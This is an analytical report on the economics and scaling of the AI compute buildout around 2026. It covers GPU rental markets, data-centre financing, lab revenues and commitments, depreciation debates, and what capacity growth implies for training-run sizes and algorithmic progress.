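It would also help to know how much of the time tenants run jobs on the GPUs they rent. The two figures would separate a shortage from hoarding:

| GPUs with a paying customer | Rented time in use | Likely explanation |
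|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | High | A shortage, if buyers are still looking |
| Nearly all | Low | Hoarding or poor scheduling |
| Many unrented | High | Enough capacity at current prices |
| Many unrented | Low | A glut |

Providers can see whether a GPU is drawing much power, so they could estimate the second figure without looking at their customers' work. They have little reason to publish the estimate if it shows that customers are paying for machines they don't need.

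Outsiders could test whether capacity is short without the providers' help. A researcher could ask 50 randomly chosen providers for 8, 64 and 1,000 GPUs at their advertised prices, and record how many could deliver within two weeks. SemiAnalysis' search for 64 GPUs was an informal version of this test. Repeating the test every month with the same method would show whether buyers were being turned away, and would avoid counting one customer's request five times.

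## Whether future revenue can pay for the buildout

A company with more customers than it can serve in 2026 can still lose money on a data centre it orders that year. The site may not open until 2028 and then has to earn back its cost over several years, so its profit depends on GPU rents around 2030 rather than on today's.

Suppose a company orders a site with 100 megawatts of IT power and 48,000 GB300 GPUs. At Epoch AI's average cost, it pays $2.6 billion for servers and networks and $1.2 billion for land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. It borrows all of this at 8%, repays the first part over five years and the second over 15, and spends $150 million a year on electricity, staff and repairs. Its costs come to about $940 million a year, or $2.24 per GPU-hour if customers rent every hour. A reserved B300 cost about $5 an hour in November 2026, so the order looks safe. But the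 result depends on later rents:

| Rent when the site opens in 2028 | Rent after that | Total profit over five years |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Stays at $5 | $5.8 billion |
| $5 | Falls 20% a year | $2.4 billion |
| $3 | Falls 20% a year | −$0.5 billion |

In the last case, the company makes money in 2028 and 2029, then loses more than it made over the next three years as rents fall below its costs. A five-year take-or-pay contract at $5 would move that loss to the customer, probably an AI lab, which would need enough revenue to keep paying well above the market price.

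For the buildout as a whole to pay, three things must hold:

1. Revenue from the use of AI keeps growing.
2. Chips earn money for as long as their owners' accounts assume.
3. Lenders and shareholders keep providing money until the revenue arrives.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It was about $17 billion in the third quarter alone. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

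Annualised revenue, which scales recent sales to a full year, is more current. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). By the end of October it was $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's passed $40 billion by August, roughly double its level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). The two companies count revenue differently, so the sum of their figures is only a rough total.

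Revenue growth slowed in the autumn. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 47% in the third quarter, after more than 140% in the second. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, attributes this to the disappointing debut of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model and to customers who haven't increased their spending. Annualised figures also deserve some caution. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI's was nearing $70 billion, far above the roughly $50 billion later reported for that month.

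The two labs differ even more in what they spend. Anthropic earned more than $2 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. Its operating profit for the first half was $1.62 billion, excluding share-based pay and some other non-cash charges. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) puts the loss at about $10.9 billion, and Landymore puts it at $13.5 billion.

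The main objection to relying on this revenue is that customers can leave, while the labs have committed to costs years ahead. By November, Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, so payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Revenue of $81 billion a year would cover the first year's payments and leave little for staff and other costs, but it would not cover the later payments.

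Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by nearly half to cover the average later payment. That is modest compared with its growth in 2026, but growth can stop quickly, as OpenAI's did in the autumn. Price competition could also hold revenue down, since a lab that halves its prices has to sell twice as much to earn the same amount. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are accurate, there is still roughly a one in ten chance that revenue will be lower than planned.

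A lab in financial trouble could cut its research. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. It could use some of that computing capacity to serve customers instead, if there were enough demand. But cutting research would not release it from its contracts, and its models might fall behind its competitors'.

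### Two estimates of the revenue needed

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known sceptical estimate in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He started with Nvidia's expected sales of AI chips, about $150 billion a year. He doubled this because chips are about half the cost of owning a data centre, then doubled it again to give the companies using the chips a gross margin of 50%. The result was $600 billion in required annual revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time was $3.4 billion.

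Chips bought in one year earn money over several, so the industry would need $600 billion a year only after buying at that pace for the whole life of a chip. The figure is therefore not the revenue AI companies needed in 2024.

A similar calculation for 2026 can start from the hyperscalers' capital spending. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $241 billion for 2024, $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, a total of $1.43 trillion. This total already includes buildings, so only Cahn's second doubling applies, which gives about $2.9 trillion, or $570 billion a year over five years. Anthropic and OpenAI together bring in about $131 billion, a little under a quarter of that annual amount.

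The two labs don't have to earn all of the $570 billion. Some of the spending is for ordinary cloud computing, and buildings last much longer than five years. Many of the chips are also used to select posts and advertisements, and their contribution is counted in advertising revenue. But the total leaves out what neoclouds buy for themselves, and the $1.1 trillion that analysts forecast for 2027 would raise the revenue needed by up to $440 billion a year.

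In the spring, *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) put actual AI revenue at roughly $50 billion to $100 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone have since passed the top of that range. Their combined revenue would reach $570 billion within a year at their average growth rate for 2026. At their rate since the summer, slightly more than doubling each year, it would take about two years. If Anthropic's growth stalled as OpenAI's did, companies would probably never recover much of their spending. Cahn was right about the size of the gap in 2024, but the gap didn't mean that customers wouldn't pay for AI.

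The consulting firm Bain estimated in its *Global Technology Report 2025* that companies would need about $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for enough computing to meet demand. It expected a shortfall of $800 billion, even if American companies moved their own computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested everything they saved by using AI. The shortfall is based on existing budgets and savings, so it leaves out new products that people might pay for.

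Bain's forecast assumed investment of about $500 billion a year, which the hyperscalers passed in 2026. If spending stays this high, the revenue needed is more than $2 trillion by Bain's reasoning. The two labs' $131 billion would have to double every year for about four years to reach even $2 trillion, though other companies would supply part of that revenue.

### How long a chip earns

When a company buys a server, it pays at once but deducts the cost from its profit gradually, as depreciation, over the server's useful life. In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued that hyperscalers were assuming useful lives that were too long. Most assumed five or six years, but Burry said that chips on a two-to-three-year product cycle lose their value sooner. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation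 by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

Suppose two companies each buy $30 billion of servers that earn $12 billion a year before depreciation:

| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly depreciation | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Yearly profit in the first three years | $2 billion | $7 billion |
| Value still in the accounts after three years | $0 | $15 billion |

Both companies have the same cash. If the servers bring in revenue for six years, the second company's accounts are more accurate. If they stop after three, the second company has to write off $15 billion at once, which leaves $6 billion of the $21 billion in profit it had reported.

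GPU rental prices in 2026 were evidence against Burry's argument. An H100 bought for $35,000 in late 2023 and depreciated over six years would have a book value of $17,500 after three. At the one-year contract price of March 2026, with running costs of $4,000 a year, it would earn that back in about 13 months. Even at the low price of October 2025, it would take about 19 months, well within the three years left. Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% that year by May. Customers were still renting A100s six years after the chip's release.

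This is good evidence about chips from 2020 to 2023, but most of the world's capacity is newer. Chips bought in 2026 will be three years old in 2029. By then they will compete with a much larger stock, and the shortage that supported rents for old chips may be over. A shortage of electricity could also shorten their lives by giving owners a reason to replace them with more efficient chips. In 2025, Amazon moved slightly towards Burry's view by cutting the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, partly because of the pace of AI development.

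Dubach asks what happens if the cost of running models falls 100-fold before companies have written off their chips. Old chips would not necessarily become worthless, because many of the savings come from better models and software, which can run on old chips too. Owners would lose if customers responded by using fewer chips rather than more AI.

### Who pays in the meantime

For years, hyperscalers could pay for their data centres with cash from their other businesses. But Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow and Amazon's was doing so, while Microsoft's would not until 2028.

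Spending then rose faster than analysts had expected. Their average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion over the 12 months to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier. By late October, Alphabet and Meta also had negative free cash flow, earlier than Epoch AI's trends implied. The five companies had by then committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited by The Next Web. That count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

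How much outside money hyperscalers need depends on when their spending levels off. In the forecasts that Vanguard collects, spending reaches $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stays close to that until 2030. If cash flow matches spending in 2026 and keeps growing 23% a year, it will fall short of spending by a total of less than $200 billion in 2027 and 2028, then exceed it in 2029. If cash flow grows at the same rate but spending keeps growing 70% a year, the shortfall will be about $365 billion in 2027 and over $1 trillion in 2028. These sums leave out dividends and share buybacks.

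The smaller shortfall looks manageable. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. All five companies remain profitable. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) adds that Epoch AI's extrapolation doesn't allow for new data centres making cash flow grow faster. Microsoft's AI business, for example, had reached $37 billion a year and grown 123%. The larger shortfall would be much harder to fund unless AI revenue grew enormously.

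Lenders and investors were more selective about smaller companies in November 2026. CoreWeave could borrow at much lower rates when customer contracts backed the loan. According to Dina, it had also raised about $4.2 billion in the third quarter from convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares, and set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares.

The labs also differed in how easily they could raise money. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). OpenAI, meanwhile, was struggling to complete a funding round of at most $20 billion, after lowering its target. Investors were still funding AI,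 but they had become choosier about which companies they backed.

### Anthropic's borrowed data centres

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how a young company can pay for infrastructure that costs far more than the company earns. Anthropic announced a $50 billion buildout in the United States in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt for the project, and lenders had arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

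The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company borrows the money and owns the chips, as in CoreWeave's contract-backed loans, and repays the lenders from Anthropic's payments on a five-year lease. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and it covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Broadcom would owe at most $29 billion.

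Lenders accepted 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom has promised to support and wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without that promise. The promise explains only part of the difference, because the lenders who have it are also first in line for repayment. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, and Google partly protects those lenders if Fluidstack, the tenant, stops paying rent.

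Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in the leading labs' computing. The Information says capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030, which together imply investment of several trillion dollars. Epoch AI has the better evidence for 2026, since lenders did provide the money. But its case covers one fast-growing lab with strong partners, and a neocloud with weaker customers may well find it harder to raise capital than to get chips.

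The arrangement may also be hard to repeat at a much larger scale. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would take up to $700 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion of it to support the same share. If demand for AI collapsed, Broadcom would have to pay lenders just as its chip sales were falling.

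### When suppliers fund their customers

Critics call such deals circular financing. The best-known example is Nvidia's September 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which intended to fill its data centres with Nvidia's systems. Critics make the same complaint about Nvidia's support for CoreWeave.

Suppose a chip designer invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost the designer $3 billion to make. The designer reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of gross profit, but it has $3 billion less cash and owns shares in the lab that may turn out to be worthless. An investor who treats those sales as a sign of demand will overestimate demand from other buyers.

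Defenders of circular financing usually point out that suppliers in many industries help customers buy, as carmakers do with car loans. Some of the money also comes from outside these arrangements. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, although some of these may be startups spending investors' money. In the TPU deal, outside lenders provided the cash, some of them without Broadcom's promise.

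Supplier funding does the most harm when the customer can't find enough paying users, because the supplier is then paying for capacity that nobody will need. It is also dangerous when a supplier promises more than it could pay in a downturn, or when investors can't tell from its accounts how much it has promised. Anthropic's revenue makes the first problem unlikely for now. OpenAI is a greater worry because its costs are about twice its revenue and its sales have stopped growing.

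### Bubbles and the fibre-optic boom

People who call the buildout a bubble may mean that AI companies' shares cost too much or that companies are building too many data centres. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion in November, and justifying that would require more than $500 billion on the same assumptions. Anthropic could earn much less than that and still pay for all its computing, even though its shareholders would be badly disappointed.

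Critics who say the AI industry is overbuilding usually compare it to the fibre-optic boom around 2000. Telephone companies borrowed heavily to lay cable, and their suppliers helped finance it. Lucent, an American equipment maker, promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and other financing. The telephone companies relied on a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Better equipment also let each fibre carry far more data. By some estimates, less than 5% of the fibre was in use after the crash. The network companies Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

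Internet traffic kept growing during the crash, but more slowly than the builders had assumed. Rising use of AI would likewise not save a company that had borrowed on forecasts of faster growth.

The comparison also fails on usage and lifespan. Much of the fibre carried no data during the boom, while customers rented nearly every available H100 in early 2026. Fibre also lasts for decades, so the surplus depressed prices for years. Chips age quickly, so a glut would shrink much faster once companies stopped buying, but less of the investment would keep its value. Land, buildings and power equipment, which could be reused for later chips, account for only about a third of a data centre's cost.

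Hyperscalers also have large profits from other businesses, which most of the companies that laid fibre lacked. This is probably the best reason to expect a milder crash, though it weakens as hyperscalers borrow more. Neoclouds and OpenAI already look more like the telephone companies of 2000.

After the fibre crash, new owners bought the networks cheaply and kept them running. A failed neocloud's lenders would probably keep its GPUs running too, as long as rents covered the operating costs. Most installed chips could stay in use even if investors lost a great deal, but companies would order far fewer new ones.

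## What the buildout implies for forecasts of AI scaling

Growth in the world's computing capacity doesn't lead straight to better AI models. To get from one to the other, a forecaster has to estimate how much of the world's capacity a frontier lab can use, how much of that the lab spends on research and development, how much of the research computing goes into a single training run, and how capable a model the run produces. Each of these can grow faster or slower than the one before it. The table follows an invented lab through two years, with each percentage a share of the row above:

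| | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity (H100e) | 10 million | 30 million | 3 times |
| The lab's capacity | 1 million (10%) | 3.6 million (12%) | 3.6 times |
| Research and development | 600,000 (60%) | 1.44 million (40%) | 2.4 times |
| Largest training run, averaged over the year | 60,000 (10%) | 72,000 (5%) | 1.2 times |

World computing capacity tripled, but the largest training run grew by only a fifth, because the lab used a larger share of its chips to serve customers and a larger share of the rest for experiments.

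The new model could still be much better than the old one if algorithms improved. Researchers track both sources of progress with effective compute, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes as training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If the lab's new methods got the same result from a third of the operations, its effective compute would grow 3.6 times.

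Real labs change these shares too. The research share of OpenAI's computing fell to about half in 2025. In *Compute Forecast*, Romeo Dean (2025) expected a leading lab's research share to rise instead, leaving only about a fifth of its capacity for serving customers by the end of 2027. About a fifth would go to training runs, another fifth to generating training data, 35% to experiments and most of the rest to running AI systems that do research. Outsiders mostly have to guess at such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how that company divides its computing, and forecasts would improve if other labs published the same.

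### How long the labs can outgrow the world

A lab can grow faster than the world's capacity only by taking a larger share of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI worked out how long that could last for OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose the two labs together use 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their computing every year, while the world's capacity triples. After t years, their share is:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

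The labs' share of the world's AI computing capacity doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Soon after that, the labs' capacity can grow only as fast as the world total.

The timing depends heavily on the growth rates:

| Assumption | Years until the two labs' share reaches 80% |
|---|---|
| As in Epoch AI's illustration | 4.8 |
| The labs start with 15% | 5.8 |
| The world grows 2.6 times a year | 3.2 |
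| The labs grow 3.5 times a year | 9.0 |
| The labs grow 3.5 times and the world 2.6 times | 4.7 |

The starting share is sound, since the two labs had about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 18% of the 16 million that may have been running worldwide. Threefold annual growth in world capacity now looks too high, since the latest figure is 2.6 times. If the world total grows more slowly, the labs can't keep outgrowing it for as long.

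Fourfold annual growth in the labs' computing is harder to check, because the best recent evidence is about spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, and OpenAI's threefold. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so four times the spending would normally buy about five times the computing. But GPU rents rose in 2026, and if a lab paid 30% more per GPU-hour, four times the spending would buy only about three times the computing.

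OpenAI's plans suggest slightly slower growth. According to Epoch AI, the company expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. With computing per watt growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, its computing capacity would grow by a factor of about 3.5 a year. The last row of the table is therefore probably the most realistic for OpenAI, and it gives nearly the same date as the original illustration.

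In the illustration, the two labs also take over almost everyone else's chips, which is unlikely. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's capacity and need much of it for advertising, search and their own models. If OpenAI and Anthropic could never get more than half of the total, they would reach that limit in a little over three years at Epoch AI's growth rates. They could therefore reach it around 2029, even if neither lab comes near 80%.

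To keep quadrupling after that, the labs would need the whole industry to quadruple. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, capital spending would have to roughly triple annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to $3 trillion in 2028 and over $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI notes that $1 trillion is already almost 1% of the world's economic output, and thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up the economy.

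Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly at that point. Even if spending stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips, and each year's chips would be better. Suppose the world has 50 million H100e, 30 million of them added in the past year, and better chips raise each year's additions by 30%. The stock would grow 1.8 times in the next year and 1.6 times in the year after. The labs could also slow down before they run out of room to expand, for example if their revenue keeps growing as slowly as it did in autumn 2026.

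### Checking the AI 2027 forecast

Dean wrote *Compute Forecast* in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. It is one of the few detailed forecasts of the world's computing capacity old enough to check. Dean expected the total to grow 2.25 times a year and reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027:

| End of year | Dean's figure (H100e) | Later estimate (H100e) |
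|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | About 6.7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | About 50 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 125–135 million if recent growth continues |

The forecast has held up well so far. If capacity grows 2.25 times a year from 20 million at the end of 2025, it will reach 101 million by the end of 2027. At the latest rate of 2.6 times a year, it would reach 135 million, and at threefold growth, 180 million. Extending the trend in annual additions gives about 125 million, with the world passing 100 million around the autumn of 2027, a few months earlier than forecast.

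Some of this accuracy came from two errors that cancelled out. Dean's starting figure for the end of 2024 was about a quarter too high, but Dean's figures imply that capacity would double in 2025, and it tripled. Applying Dean's growth rate to the correct starting total would have given a forecast of about 15 million for the end of 2025.

Dean got the growth rate by multiplying two trends. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to make 1.65 times as many of them, with production limited mainly by packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean identified the right bottlenecks but underestimated how much companies would spend. He forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026. The hyperscalers alone are spending about $777 billion that year, though some of it is for ordinary cloud computing.

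Dean's figures for the leading lab also look reasonable. They put its power use at about 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027, which is close to OpenAI's own plan.

None of this is much evidence for the rest of the scenario, since the world could have 100 million H100e in 2027 without an AI system able to run a research programme. Dean based the totals on supply chains and described them as relatively independent of the story in *AI 2027*. The later parts of the forecast, on how a lab would use its chips to automate research, assume the rapid progress that the scenario describes.

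### What Anthropic's small training runs mean

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the size of these training runs had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

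A run of that size takes up little of Anthropic's capacity. An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and a training run might reach 40% of that speed:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours

All of Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 could have done this in about two and a half days. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, it would cost $163 million, less than 2% of what the company spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The total cost of developing a model is much higher because it also includes experiments and failed runs.

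Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest and most capable models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov still lowered several guesses, including one for the initial training of a frontier model in 2027, which fell from 6 × 10^27 operations to about 1.5 × 10^27.

Anthropic benefits if people think it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. But its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic also wants regulators to lower the threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10^26 operations to 10^25, which would cover more of its own models. That makes it less likely that Anthropic understated its training compute.

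The figures weaken forecasts of a model's ability based only on its training compute. If outsiders overestimated the operations in a run, they also underestimated the gains from algorithms. Suppose older methods would have needed 12 × 10^26 operations to match a model's performance. An analyst who thinks the model used 4 × 10^26 operations would infer a threefold gain from algorithms, but if it used 10^26, the gain was twelvefold. Epoch AI had found that the compute in frontier training runs was growing four to five times a year, but it has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the trend may have broken since then without outsiders noticing.

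Reinforcement learning partly explains why compute and ability are only loosely connected. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores come from somewhat different test set-ups, so small differences mean little.

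In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Kaplan thinks loss is an incomplete guide to what a model can do, but "still a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute". A forecaster who knows only a run's training compute therefore has the weaker of the two measures.

### Better algorithms need computing too

Capacity still matters because researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas, many of which fail. These tests take chips, so a lab can need a great deal of computing even if its final runs are small.

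Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how labour and computing work together:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this equation, labour includes work by AI systems. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, doubling computing alone speeds it up by 37%, and doubling both doubles the pace. These figures depend on assumed exponents, although Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation.

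By one internal measure, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had extensive access to Anthropic, attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI doing research work. Tadepalli objects that when AI makes a lab's researchers faster, the lab has a strong reason to buy more research computing, because research labour and computing are each more useful with more of the other. Allowing for that extra computing reduces AI's own share of the speed-up to less than half.

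Outsiders can't easily determine how much AI R&D is accelerating at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### One huge site or several

Epoch AI writes that larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models, which is true for the very largest runs. But a run of 10^26 operations needs only about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. In August 2024, the largest site in the world, Google's Papillion, had more than twice that many.

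The size of the largest data centre reveals little about the size of training runs. New Carlisle, the largest site at the end of 2025, had 470,000 H100e and could have completed a run of 10^26 operations in about six days. Anthropic was its only user, yet most of the models the company released in 2026 needed fewer operations than that. Anthropic also used the chips for other work, such as experiments, reinforcement learning and answering customers' requests.

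Training runs may get larger. A run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations, which is Nesov's guess, would need about 480,000 H100e for 90 days. That is a third of Colossus 2's capacity, so the run could fit in one existing site if a single lab had enough of that capacity.

A lab without such a site could spread the run over several. If each site trains complete copies of the model and first averages the adjustments from its own chips, the sites need to exchange only one combined set of adjustments per step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that set is 2 terabytes. A 10-terabit-per-second link would carry it in 1.6 seconds, and a 1-terabit-per-second link would take 16. If a step otherwise lasts 20 seconds, the faster link adds at most 8% to the time and the slower one at most 80%. Distance adds only about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometres.

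Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across sites. Much of the work is running the model on practice tasks, which separate sites can do much as they run it for customers. The sites need only occasionally send back results and receive updated parameters.

A lab's total research computing is therefore a better guide to its coming models than the size of its largest site. The users of a record site could train a larger model than before, but they may choose not to. Nesov mentions a pretraining run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed ways for labs to limit their own pace.

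A small site may still be able to train a strong model. The roughly 81,000 H100e at Huawei's Horinger campus could do 10^26 operations in about five weeks if the chips worked together as well as H100s. China's shortage of computing would probably limit the number of experiments its labs can run and customers they can serve more than their ability to complete one such training run. backslashN makes a similar point about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since unmonitored clusters may already be big enough to train dangerous models.

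### If computing growth slows

How much a slowdown in computing would delay better models depends on algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements work better in larger training runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient in one of 10^25. If training runs stop growing, new methods of this kind will bring smaller gains.

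A rough forecast can start from Davidson's main example, in which a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. At the 2025 scale, however, they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

| Case | Training compute, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly gain | Time for effective compute to grow tenfold |
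|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep improving | 3 times | 3.3 times | 1 year |
| Compute frozen, gains don't depend on scale | None | 3.3 times | 1.9 years |
| Compute frozen, gains depend on scale | None | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |

In this example, freezing training compute makes a year's progress take two and a half years. Most of the delay comes from the loss of compute growth itself. Davidson is mainly interested in whether AI systems could improve their own algorithms explosively on fixed hardware, and concludes that dependence on scale is probably only a small obstacle, because companies seem to measure algorithmic gains every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time.

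A complete freeze is also harsher than most forecasts. Dean expected limits on advanced chipmaking to slow growth in chip production from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25 times after 2027. With chips still becoming 1.35 times as efficient each year, the computing capacity produced annually would grow about 1.7 times a year.

The table leaves out the effect of slower computing growth on research. If a lab's research computing grew by a factor of 1.7 in a year instead of 4, then by Greenblatt's formula, the pace of its software progress at the end of the year would be (1.7 ÷ 4)^0.45, or 68%, of what it would otherwise have been. The lab could make up the difference by doubling its research labour, but it would need another doubling for every further year of slow growth. After three years, it would need eight times as much labour to match the pace of software progress it would have had with faster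 growth, and its training runs would still be smaller than planned.

AI systems might supply that labour. Cotra estimates that progress at Anthropic could have doubled only if AI had made its researchers several times as productive, perhaps ten times. Staff reported being about twelve times as productive. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. In that case, a slowdown in chip production around 2029 would come too late to matter much.

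Cotra's estimate assumes that research computing stayed on its earlier trend. In a simple version of the model, with labour and computing equally important, finding better algorithms 2.5 times as fast would require 2.5², or about 6, times as much labour. If research computing had also grown to twice its earlier trend, about 3 times as much labour would be enough. Tadepalli's argument implies that something like this happened at Anthropic. If so, part of the recent acceleration depended on the buildout, and the acceleration would weaken if the lab could no longer add research computing so quickly.
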